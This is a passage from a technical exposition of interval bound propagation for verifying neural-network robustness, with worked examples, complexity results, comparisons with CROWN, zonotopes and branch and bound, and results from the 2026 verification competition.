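|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 3 − h₁ − h₂ | 1 | 2 | [−1, 3] | [1, 3] |

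Every range is exact until the last row, where IBP gives a lower limit of −1. The check therefore fails, although the true minimum is 1 and the network is robust.

The output cannot be −1, because that would require both hidden units to equal 2, and h₁ equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h₂ is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ when both units are positive and the positive unit's value when only one is, so it is at most 2 in either case. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), but IBP uses the whole square around it. IBP bounds loosen with depth mainly because IBP ignores the dependence between units.

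If each input varies from −ε to ε instead, IBP bounds each hidden unit above by 2ε, so its lower bound on the score difference is 3 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.75. The true minimum is 3 − 2ε, so the network is safe for every ε below 1.5, but IBP cannot verify that it is safe when ε is between 0.75 and 1.5.

### About two forward passes

Matrix products dominate the running time of most networks. A forward pass takes one product per layer, while IBP takes two, Wc for the centre and |W|r for the radius. The remaining steps need only a few operations per unit.

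The sign-splitting form of the rule takes four products, because each limit combines a product with W⁺ and a product with W⁻. Standard matrix routines multiply by every entry, including zeros, so this form takes twice as many multiplications as the centre-and-radius form. If the routines skipped the zeros, it would take no more, because wherever one of the two matrices has a non-zero entry, the other has a zero. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units, a forward pass takes 78,400 multiplications, IBP takes 156,800 and sign-splitting takes 313,600. Gowal and colleagues note that converting between limits and centres adds a slight overhead, which the saving easily justifies.

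They also published timings from 2018 for training a small convolutional network on MNIST with a Titan Xp graphics processor. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training method | Time per epoch | Relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 s | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 s | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training with seven attack steps | 8.5 s | 5.7 |
| A method based on dual linear programs | 2 min | 80 |

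Adversarial training attacks each image and trains the network on the result, so it gives no guarantee. It still took more than twice as long as IBP. The dual-based method does give a guarantee, but it took about 34 times as long as IBP, even with a shortcut based on random projections.

The hardware is now old, but the ratios still roughly hold. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists the time per training step for current methods in multiples of T, the time for one standard step. Computing and training on IBP bounds takes 2T, and adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T. The paper's own method combines IBP with adversarial examples and adds a forward pass through a second network, so each step takes slightly more than (M + 2)T.

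Their measured times give a rough estimate of how long IBP alone takes. They trained a seven-layer network on MNIST for 70 epochs, using part of an A100 graphics processor. Training took 68 minutes with one attack step and 200 minutes with ten. If the attack ran without restarts, each of the nine extra steps added about 12.6 seconds per epoch. The two passes for IBP would then take about 25 seconds per epoch.

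Certifying a trained network can take much longer than training it, because networks trained this way usually need a stronger check than IBP. Melis and colleagues first attack each image that the network classifies correctly. If the attack fails, they try IBP, then two tighter methods based on linear relaxations, and finally an exhaustive search with a limit of 400 seconds. Each check runs only on the images the previous ones couldn't settle. Total certification time ranged from 13 minutes for MNIST with ε = 0.1 to three days for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Trying IBP early makes sense even when it seldom succeeds, because a failed attempt takes almost no time.

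### A sum of absolute values

The proof of the absolute-value rule needs each term to depend on only one input. A small change to the function destroys this property. Consider

|x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₁|,

where each input varies from −1 to 1. The rule shows that each difference lies between −2 and 2, so the sum is at most 6. But no input reaches 6. The first term is 2 only if x₁ and x₂ are at opposite limits, and the other two terms make the same demand of the other two pairs. Three inputs cannot all be at opposite limits from one another, and the true maximum is 4.

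The maximum still occurs at a corner, because the function is convex. But we can no longer choose the corner one input at a time, because the best value for x₁ depends on the values of x₂ and x₃.

The same construction works for any network of nodes and links. Each node has an input between −1 and 1, and each link adds the term |xᵢ − xⱼ|. A corner of the box divides the nodes into two groups, and every link between the groups contributes 2 to the sum. The maximum over the box is therefore twice the largest number of links that any division can cut. Finding this number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

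The maximum of a sum of absolute values of linear functions over the box from −1 to 1 is called the infinity-to-one norm of the weight matrix. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) cites a paper by Rohn for the proof that computing this norm is NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Robust PCA and ℓ1-norm Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* (2015) shows that computing the norm remains NP-hard even if every weight is 1 or −1.

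*Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011), a survey, explains how to estimate this norm to within a constant factor in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (2018) includes a theorem that guaranteeing any factor below π/2, or about 1.57, is NP-hard. The same paper mentions a later method that achieves a factor of about 1.78, so the remaining gap is small.

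Two special cases are easy. If the sum has only a few terms, a program can try every combination of signs for the expressions inside the absolute values. Each combination gives a linear function, which the absolute-value rule can maximize, and the largest of these maxima is the maximum of the sum. With m terms, this takes 2ᵐ applications of the rule. The *minimum* of the sum is also easy to find, for any number of terms, because replacing each absolute value with a new variable, as in the planning problems above, gives a linear program.

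### The exact worst case of a ReLU network

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute any sum of absolute values of linear functions. Finding the exact maximum of such a network over a box is therefore NP-hard too. The problem is even harder when the output layer can have negative weights. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum within *any* multiplicative factor is then NP-hard.

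The proof turns a puzzle about graphs into a network. Suppose that every node of a graph has one of k colours. The puzzle asks for k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. This is known to be NP-hard. The network has one input per colour, and each node has a number, which the input for its colour can select. Its hidden units form narrow spikes, such as

ReLU(z + 1) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1),

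which equals 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = −1 and z = 1. One group of spikes checks that each input is close to the number of a node of the right colour. Another group checks, for each pair of colours, that the two selected nodes are connected. It does this by looking at the sum of the two inputs, which works because the node numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum.

With three colours there are three checks on single inputs and three on pairs, each worth at most 1. If the graph has three suitable nodes, the total reaches 6. Otherwise, whatever the inputs, at least one check gives 0, and the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 gives a network whose maximum is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 or less if it doesn't. Approximating the maximum, even very crudely, requires determining whether it is positive, which would solve the puzzle. The 2026 conference version of the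 paper carries out this argument over a box in which every input has the same limits, the kind of region that IBP handles.

An exact method exists for small cases. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region every unit stays on or stays off, so the network is linear there. A program can solve one linear program for each region and take the largest result. A single hidden layer of 100 units produces at most 5,051 regions when there are two inputs, which is easily manageable, but as many as 2¹⁰⁰ when there are 100 inputs.

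A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues show that trying them all is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, provided the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Under the same assumption, the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time, even if the network has only one hidden layer. Verification therefore gets much harder with each additional input, and having few inputs is not enough to guarantee that it is fast.

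These theorems are about the hardest networks, and practical ones can be much easier. Gowal and colleagues ran an integer-programming solver on a small MNIST network trained with the dual-based method, allowing ten minutes per image. The solver timed out on 3 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 and on 58 at ε = 0.3. However, that network had been trained to be verifiable, and they found the exact solver too slow for their largest model, which had 1.8 million hidden units.

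IBP avoids the hard problem by solving an easier one, in which all units in each layer vary independently over their box. The one-input-at-a-time argument then works again, but the resulting bounds can be looser. In the two-unit example, the lower limit is −1 instead of 1.

### Limits for integer-programming verifiers

Exact verifiers depend on cheap bounds too. An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU with linear inequalities, one adds a variable z that is 1 if the unit is switched on and 0 if it is switched off. Let f(x) be the unit's value before the ReLU, with minimum L and maximum U over the box. Its output y then satisfies

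y ≥ f(x), y ≥ 0, y ≤ f(x) − L(1 − z) and y ≤ Uz.

If z = 1, the first and third inequalities force y to equal f(x). If z = 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues describe this standard formulation in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* and point out that the limits L and U typically come from interval arithmetic. For a unit in the first hidden layer, L and U are exactly the two values from the absolute-value rule. For later layers, IBP gives valid limits that may be too wide.

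Narrow limits help in two ways. If L is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if U is at most 0, it is always off. In either case the verifier can drop the variable z, and each variable dropped halves the number of on-off combinations. For the remaining units, the solver usually starts by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, and narrower limits then allow fewer impossible values of y.

The inequalities still allow some impossible values even when L and U are exact. Anderson and colleagues give the example f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The centre value is −0.5 and the spread is 1, so L = −1.5 and U = 0.5. At x = (1, 0), f is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the inequalities also allow y = 0.25 when z = 0.5.

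The error can be much larger with more inputs. For a sum of n inputs that each vary from −γ to γ, with n even, the inequalities allow y = nγ/2 at points where the true output is 0. This happens because L and U describe the whole box rather than the particular input x. Anderson and colleagues derive a complete set of inequalities that removes this error for a single unit. There are exponentially many, but finding one that a given point violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the solver can add them as needed. In their experiments on MNIST networks, this sometimes reduced solving time by orders of magnitude.

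### Power grids

IBP works for any calculation made of linear functions and simple non-linear steps, trained or not. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to planning electricity supply. A grid operator decides how much each generator produces and how much flexible demand to serve, aiming to maximise the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity to consumers minus the cost of generating it. The plan should also keep every line within its limit if any single line fails.

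In a common simplified model, the flow on each line is a linear function of generation and demand. Tekeler and colleagues subtract a penalty for each overloaded line and for each point in the grid where supply and demand don't balance. The penalties use absolute values and ReLUs of linear functions, so the calculation has the same structure as a neural network. The inputs form a box because each generator and flexible demand has its own lower and upper limits. IBP then gives an upper bound on the surplus that any plan can achieve.

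They tested this on 275 cases from a competition, with grids of 3 to 8,316 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the optimal plan for grids of up to 617 buses but ran into memory limits on larger ones. For each grid size that Gurobi could solve, the IBP bound was on average less than 4% away from the optimal surplus, and the largest difference was 22.56%. At 617 buses, IBP was on average about 15,000 times faster than Gurobi, and up to 32,190 times faster. For the largest grid, with 6,289 possible line failures, IBP took an average of 23.8 seconds for one time period.

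The speed comparison needs some caution because IBP ran on a modern graphics processor and produces only a limit on the surplus, while Gurobi also produces a plan that achieves it. This problem is also not hard in the sense of the previous section. The penalties lower a quantity the operator wants to raise, so the whole task is a linear program, though a very large one.

The small average difference may also be due more to the test cases than to IBP. Interval arithmetic treats generation and demand as independent, so it can combine the highest demand with the lowest generation. The penalty for imbalance does little to prevent this, because the smallest possible penalty is zero whenever the imbalance's interval contains zero. The bound is probably close to the optimum only when generation costs are small compared with the value of the electricity. Nobody knows how close it is for grids of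 more than 617 buses.

The bound is still useful for screening. If the upper bound on the surplus is negative, no plan can have a positive surplus, so there is no need to search for one. The upper bound was negative for at least one time period in all 25 cases with 2,000 buses and in 12 of the 25 cases with 8,316 buses.

### Simulations and rotated images

Engineers often know a material property only as a range and want the resulting range of a stress or a displacement. The usual approach runs two optimisations for each point of the simulated object, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. Even if a neural network replaces the slow physical simulation, two optimisations of 100 steps each take 200 network evaluations per point, whereas IBP takes the equivalent of about two.

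*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) compares IBP with several alternatives for this task. One of them, CROWN, uses linear relaxations and gives tighter bounds, but it needed substantially more memory in the software used for the comparison. In all such applications, the guarantee covers only the network, so if the network predicts the stress badly, the true stress can lie outside a correctly computed interval.

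Rotations and changes of brightness need an extra step before IBP can start. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) start with a range for the angle or the brightness, calculate the resulting interval for each pixel, and pass the box formed by these intervals through the network. As in the earlier brightness example, the box also contains many images that no transformation in the range can produce.

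The remedy is to split the range of brightness changes into small pieces and check each one separately. If the brightness changes by up to 0.1 in either direction, the box has half-widths of up to 0.1. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces gives ten boxes with half-widths of at most 0.01, which together still contain every permitted image but far fewer other images. The network is robust over the whole range if all ten checks succeed. Ten IBP checks take about as much computation as 20 forward passes, which is practical. Splitting every pixel's interval in the same way would create far too many boxes to check, but here only one number varies.

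Yang and colleagues report that their verifier is 60 to 42,600 times faster per image than the best earlier one for such transformations. Most of this gain comes from calculating the pixel intervals, previously the slowest step, in parallel on a graphics processor, rather than from IBP itself. The speedup let them check complete test sets of 10,000 images, where earlier studies had checked 100 or 200.

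They also applied the method to a network for autonomous driving that predicts a number instead of a class. This output has no rival class to compare with, so they report the smallest interval that contains the results for all the pieces. Whether this interval is acceptable depends on how far the output can safely be from the correct value.

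## Why the bound loosens with depth, and how to tighten it

IBP's bound for the two-unit network was loose because a box doesn't capture how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other, so the box included points that no allowed input can produce. In a deeper network, every layer adds more of these points.

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect and know it from programs that enclose the solutions of differential equations. Such a program moves a set of possible states forward in short time steps and wraps it in a new box after each step. Krukowski and colleagues explain that shorter steps make the overestimate larger because the program wraps the set more often. In a neural network, each layer corresponds to a time step.

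### Eight rotations

The effect doesn't need any non-linear steps. Suppose a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, turning (x₁, x₂) into

((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

Eight layers that each rotate the plane by 45 degrees return every point to its starting place. Each layer's four weights have absolute value 1/√2, so for a square input box with centre (0, 0) and half-widths 1, the absolute-value rule gives each output of the first layer a half-width of √2. These bounds are exact for one layer, since the rotated square is a diamond whose corners lie √2 from the centre. But interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the next layer the smallest upright square around the diamond, which has twice the diamond's area.

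The table gives the half-widths after several layers. Tightness is the width of the exact box divided by the width of the IBP box.

| Layers | Exact half-width | Half-width from IBP | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 1/16 |

After eight layers the box is 16 times too wide in both directions, although the rule made no error at any single layer.

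### Absolute values before or after multiplying

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for this loss in purely linear networks, which have layers but no activation functions. Let the weight matrices be W₁, …, W_L and the input radius r. Then

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| r,
radius from IBP = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| r.

Both boxes have the same centre. The first line is the absolute-value rule, since a chain of linear layers is a linear function whose weights are the product of the layers' matrices.

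Each entry of that product is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Contributions with opposite signs cancel in this sum, but IBP prevents this by taking the absolute values of the weights before multiplying. Its radius is never too small, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

The two-unit network shows this if we leave out its ReLUs. The score difference is then 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 3 − 2x₁. The two paths from x₂ contribute −1 and 1, which cancel. With half-widths of 1, the exact radius is 2, but IBP gives 4, so the tightness is 1/2.

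Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number scales both radii equally, so the tightness doesn't change. Tightness depends on the pattern of signs. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for every input box of a two-layer linear network if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, no two paths between them contribute with opposite signs. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, as do some networks with them.

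The condition is strict. Suppose that no weight is zero. The sign of a path's contribution is the sign of its first weight times the sign of its second, so if all paths between the same input and output agree, any two rows and two columns of the product matrix contain an even number of negative entries, and three of the four signs determine the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Even a network that outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ breaks the pattern, because its product matrix has one negative entry.

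### How fast the loss grows

Krukowski and colleagues calculate the growth for random orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every input. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. When the matrix is random, the n entries in a row have an average magnitude of about √(2/(πn)), so their absolute values add up to about √(2n/π). Each layer therefore multiplies IBP's half-widths by about √(2n/π). The exact box grows by this factor only once, however many layers there are, because a product of random orthogonal matrices is also a random orthogonal matrix. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, and after five layers IBP's box is about 4,000 times as wide as the exact box.

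This result holds for large n and for matrices drawn at random. The theorem is stated for any sequence of orthogonal maps, but its proof uses the randomness, and the claim is false without it. For example, a layer that leaves every input unchanged is orthogonal but causes no growth. The largest possible factor is √n, which the 45-degree rotation reaches for n = 2. Real networks also have activation functions and trained weights, so the formula is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the growth.

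Mao and colleagues obtain a similar result for independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, a common starting point for training. For two linear layers with n hidden units between them, the ratio of the average exact radius to the average IBP radius is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden units. The ratio shrinks as n grows because a sum of n terms with random signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). With six layers and 500 units in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.00018. Adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer network raises the ratio by only a factor of √2, as one would expect if half the hidden units output zero and so contribute no paths.

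For a trained ReLU network, the exact box is hard to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore consider a box so small that no unit switches on or off. The network is linear inside such a box, so they delete the units that are off and use the two formulas above. They compared this estimate with the exact answer from integer programming on small MNIST networks. The average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

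On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network trained against attacks with ε = 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001. This means IBP's box was about a thousand times too wide, which makes it useless for certifying such a network. Training on the IBP bounds can raise the tightness close to 1, but it lowers accuracy.

### Multiplying linear layers in advance

The remedy that takes the least computation is to merge consecutive linear layers into one before taking absolute values. For the eight rotations, the product is the identity matrix, so the rule returns the exact half-width of 1. The program multiplies the matrices once per network and reuses the result for every input.

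Suppose average pooling over pairs of neighbouring outputs directly follows the filter (−1, 2, −1) from the previous section. If every pixel has a half-width of 0.1, IBP gives a half-width of 0.4 after the convolution and still 0.4 after the pooling. Merging the two steps gives the weights (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose absolute values add up to 2, so the true half-width is 0.2.

Merging doesn't always tighten the bound. Batch normalisation after a convolution rescales each unit separately, so there is only one path through each unit and nothing to cancel. Merging the two saves time but leaves the box unchanged. More importantly, most networks have a ReLU between almost all of their linear layers, so few layers can be merged. The usual exception is the score difference, which Gowal and colleagues merge with the last layer to tighten the bound.

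### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

A program can carry dependences past a ReLU by storing each unit as an expression in the original inputs instead of as an interval. Affine arithmetic starts by writing every input as xᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ varies between −1 and 1. Linear layers combine these expressions exactly, and terms with opposite signs cancel. The program applies the absolute-value rule to an expression only when it needs a range. The points that a set of these expressions can produce form a zonotope, the shape that results from applying a linear function to a cube. The diamond in the rotation example is a zonotope, so a program that uses affine arithmetic doesn't have to wrap it in a square.

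A ReLU requires an approximation. Let z be the unit's value before the ReLU, with range [L, U]. If L ≥ 0, the expression stays as it is, and if U ≤ 0, it becomes zero. Otherwise the unit is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe a pair of parallel lines that several verifiers use here. With the slope s = U/(U − L),

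sz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ sz − sL.

The program replaces the ReLU with the line halfway between these two and adds a new variable for the error, which is at most −sL/2 in either direction.

In the two-unit network with inputs between −ε and ε, both hidden units have the range [−2ε, 2ε] before the ReLU, so s = 1/2. The expressions after it are

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)t₁,
h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)t₂,

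where t₁ and t₂ are the new variables. In the sum, x₂ cancels, leaving x₁ + ε + (ε/2)(t₁ + t₂), which is at most 3ε. The score difference is therefore at least 3 − 3ε, and the check succeeds for every ε below 1. IBP stops at 0.75, and the network is in fact robust for every ε below 1.5.

However, affine arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3 + ε for the score difference, while IBP gives the true value, 3. The affine limit is looser because the lower of the two lines permits negative outputs that a ReLU never produces. A program can compute both ranges and keep the smaller upper limit and the larger lower limit.

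Each unstable unit adds a variable, so the expressions get longer from layer to layer and the running time depends on the input. Krukowski and colleagues also tried doubleton arithmetic, which keeps accumulated errors in a separate coordinate system. Its bounds were about as tight, but it was orders of magnitude slower on large networks, and they recommend affine arithmetic.

### CROWN

CROWN also reduces everything to the original inputs, but it works backwards from the output. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues present it as one of a family of methods that differ mainly in the lines they choose. To find a lower bound on a score difference:

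1. Compute the range [L, U] of every hidden unit before its ReLU.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is U(z − L)/(U − L), which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is 0 if |L| ≥ |U| and z otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.
3. Write the score difference as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Replace each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line.
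4. Substitute the linear layer before it, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
5. Apply the absolute-value rule over the input box.

The result is a linear function that never exceeds the score difference in the box, so its minimum there is a sound lower bound. Step 4 adds the coefficients that reach the same unit along different paths, keeping their signs, so coefficients of opposite sign can cancel.

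In the two-unit network, both hidden units have the coefficient −1 in 3 − h₁ − h₂, so step 3 uses the upper lines (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Substituting them gives 3 − 2ε − x₁, whose minimum is 3 − 3ε, the same as before. For the upper limit, CROWN uses the lower lines, which are both 0, and gets the exact value, 3.

Step 1 takes most of the computation, because CROWN finds each hidden unit's range by running the same backward procedure from that unit. In a network with L layers of n units each, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, compared with about 2Ln² for IBP. A faster version takes the hidden ranges from IBP and runs the backward procedure only from the score difference.

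### Beyond one ReLU at a time

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, so α-CROWN can vary the slope. This doesn't change the lower bound on the score difference in the two-unit network, because that bound uses only the upper lines. Solving a linear program with the upper line and the lower lines of slopes 0 and 1 wouldn't help either. These three lines form a triangle around each ReLU's graph, and at the input (ε, 0) the triangles allow both hidden units to output 1.5ε, although the true outputs are ε.

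Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, following earlier work by Salman and colleagues, who showed that it applies to all the fast methods of this kind then in use. The triangle is the tightest convex region around a ReLU as a function of the single number z. One can do better by treating the ReLU as a function of all the inputs that make up z. In the two-unit network, for instance,

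h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ ε + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ ε − x₂,

because x₁ is at most ε and neither right-hand side is ever negative. Adding these inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε. The score difference is then at least 3 − 2ε, which is the exact minimum and certifies every ε below 1.5.

These inequalities are as strong as the complete set that Anderson and colleagues derived for integer programs, but they don't need the on-off variable. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use them in a fast algorithm. It starts with the usual upper lines, computes a bound and the point where it occurs, then looks for inequalities that this point violates and uses them as the new upper lines. In their experiments, the algorithm verified more images than a linear program with the full triangle for every unit. The gain is usually smaller than in the example. The inequalities treat the inputs of each unit as a box,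 which is exact in the first layer but approximate in later ones.

### Measured widths and running times

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared several of these methods on ACAS Xu, a family of small ReLU networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. CORA is a program that uses zonotopes, and NNV uses star sets, which are similar shapes with extra linear constraints. The other three rows show versions of their own method, which uses semidefinite programming.

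| Method | Average width of the first output's range | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Semidefinite, each ReLU separately | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, ReLUs in groups of up to ten | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same, with tighter hidden ranges | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the tightening |

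A network with five outputs needs ten bounds, so the last method takes at least 43 minutes of solver time per network to produce a range a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's.

The last two rows differ only in whether the hidden ranges come from IBP or from a more careful calculation. In the sixth hidden layer, the better ranges were on average 62% narrower than IBP's. When Khalife and colleagues also tracked sums and differences of pairs of units, the ranges were 96–98% narrower, which suggests that IBP's ranges there were at least 25 times too wide. Giving the tighter hidden ranges to α-CROWN narrowed its output ranges by about a third.

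The ranking depends heavily on the network, so one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. On random networks with tanh activations, CORA's ranges were only 10–36% wider than those of the semidefinite method, and it took at most 0.13 seconds, while the semidefinite method took up to 378 seconds. α-CROWN's ranges were between 24.5% narrower and 26.6% wider than the semidefinite method's. The times are only roughly comparable, because α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor in the cloud and the other programs ran on a desktop machine.

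### Splitting the box

Splitting, described earlier for brightness changes, also works on the input box, because every method so far gives tighter bounds on a smaller box.

In the two-unit network with ε = 1, IBP bounds each hidden unit by 2 and their sum by 4. Now halve the box along x₂. In the half where x₂ lies between 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so the sum of the hidden units is at most 3. The other half gives the same result with the units exchanged. More pieces bring the bound closer to the true maximum of 2:

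| Equal pieces along x₂ | Bound on h₁ + h₂ at ε = 1 | Lower bound on the score difference | IBP certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Cutting along x₂ tightens the bound because the two paths from x₂ have opposite signs. Cutting along x₁ never helps, however many pieces there are, because both hidden units still have an upper limit of 2 in the piece that contains x₁ = 1. Splitting also works well with a linear relaxation such as CROWN, which bounds the sum by 8/3 at ε = 1 on the two halves along x₂ and certifies every ε below 1.125.

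Halving the interval of every input produces 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, so splitting the inputs suits networks with few of them, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For images, verifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, assuming that it is on in one case and off in the other. The ReLU is linear in each case. Splitting on both hidden units of the small network gives four linear functions. The absolute-value rule gives a minimum of 3 − 2ε for three of them and 3 for the fourth. The final bound is the smallest of these, 3 − 2ε, which is exact.

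With u unstable units there can be 2ᵘ cases. Branch and bound is designed to avoid checking most of them. It computes a bound for the whole problem, splits the problem only if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this for each part that remains unsettled. Exact verifiers typically work this way, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

Assuming that a unit is on or off also constrains the inputs. If h₁ is on, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. If earlier splits have limited x₂ to [−1, −0.5], then x₁ must be at least 0.5, so a program can shrink the interval for x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1]. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints in this way to remove parts of the input box that are irrelevant or already verified, and to narrow the ranges of hidden units. It runs on a graphics processor without an external solver and can greatly reduce the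 number of subproblems.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 programs on machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

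The table lists some of the programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, and *Clip-and-Verify* is part of it.

| Program | Method | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Linear relaxation, zonotopes and others, with splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 |
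| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 254 | 0 |

One of the organisers wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline. It attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the advanced techniques matter far more for proving robustness than for disproving it. Splitting doesn't explain the whole gap, since the winner also used extra constraints and an integer-programming solver, and ran on a graphics processor, which SuperSimple's machine lacked.

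Agate's result is weaker evidence about IBP than it appears in the table. Agate was an early version that entered only some of the benchmarks, and a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. CORA didn't enter all the benchmarks either.

The winner solved 94% of the problems, but the networks tested are not a random sample of those in use. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and almost a third of the problems concern the same sentence classifier, which has 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. De Palma notes that, despite steady progress, verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

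## Training networks whose box bounds are tight

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves almost nothing about a normally trained network, because the boxes it computes can be a thousand times too wide. It works far better on a network trained to have narrow boxes. During training, a program can compute the IBP bounds for each example, calculate the loss from them and adjust the weights to lower it. This penalises weights that widen the boxes, even when they don't change the true worst case.

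The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows the effect if we put an adjustable weight t on x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂).

The score difference is still 3 − h₁ − h₂, and both inputs vary from −1 to 1. For every t between 0 and 1, the true minimum is 1. IBP bounds each hidden unit by 1 + t, so its lower bound is 1 − 2t. The last column shows the logistic loss at that bound:

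| t | True minimum | IBP lower bound | Loss at the IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.313 |

Training on the IBP bound therefore pushes t towards 0, where the bound is exact. At t = 0 the network ignores x₂, so ordinary accuracy falls if x₂ helps to tell the classes apart.

### The loss and its schedule

For a linear classifier, the absolute-value rule gives the exact worst-case score difference to put into the loss. For a deep network, Gowal and colleagues use the IBP bounds instead. They form a set of worst-case scores for each image, in which the correct class has the lowest score that IBP allows and every rival has the highest. The training loss is

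κ · (cross-entropy on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy on the worst-case scores),

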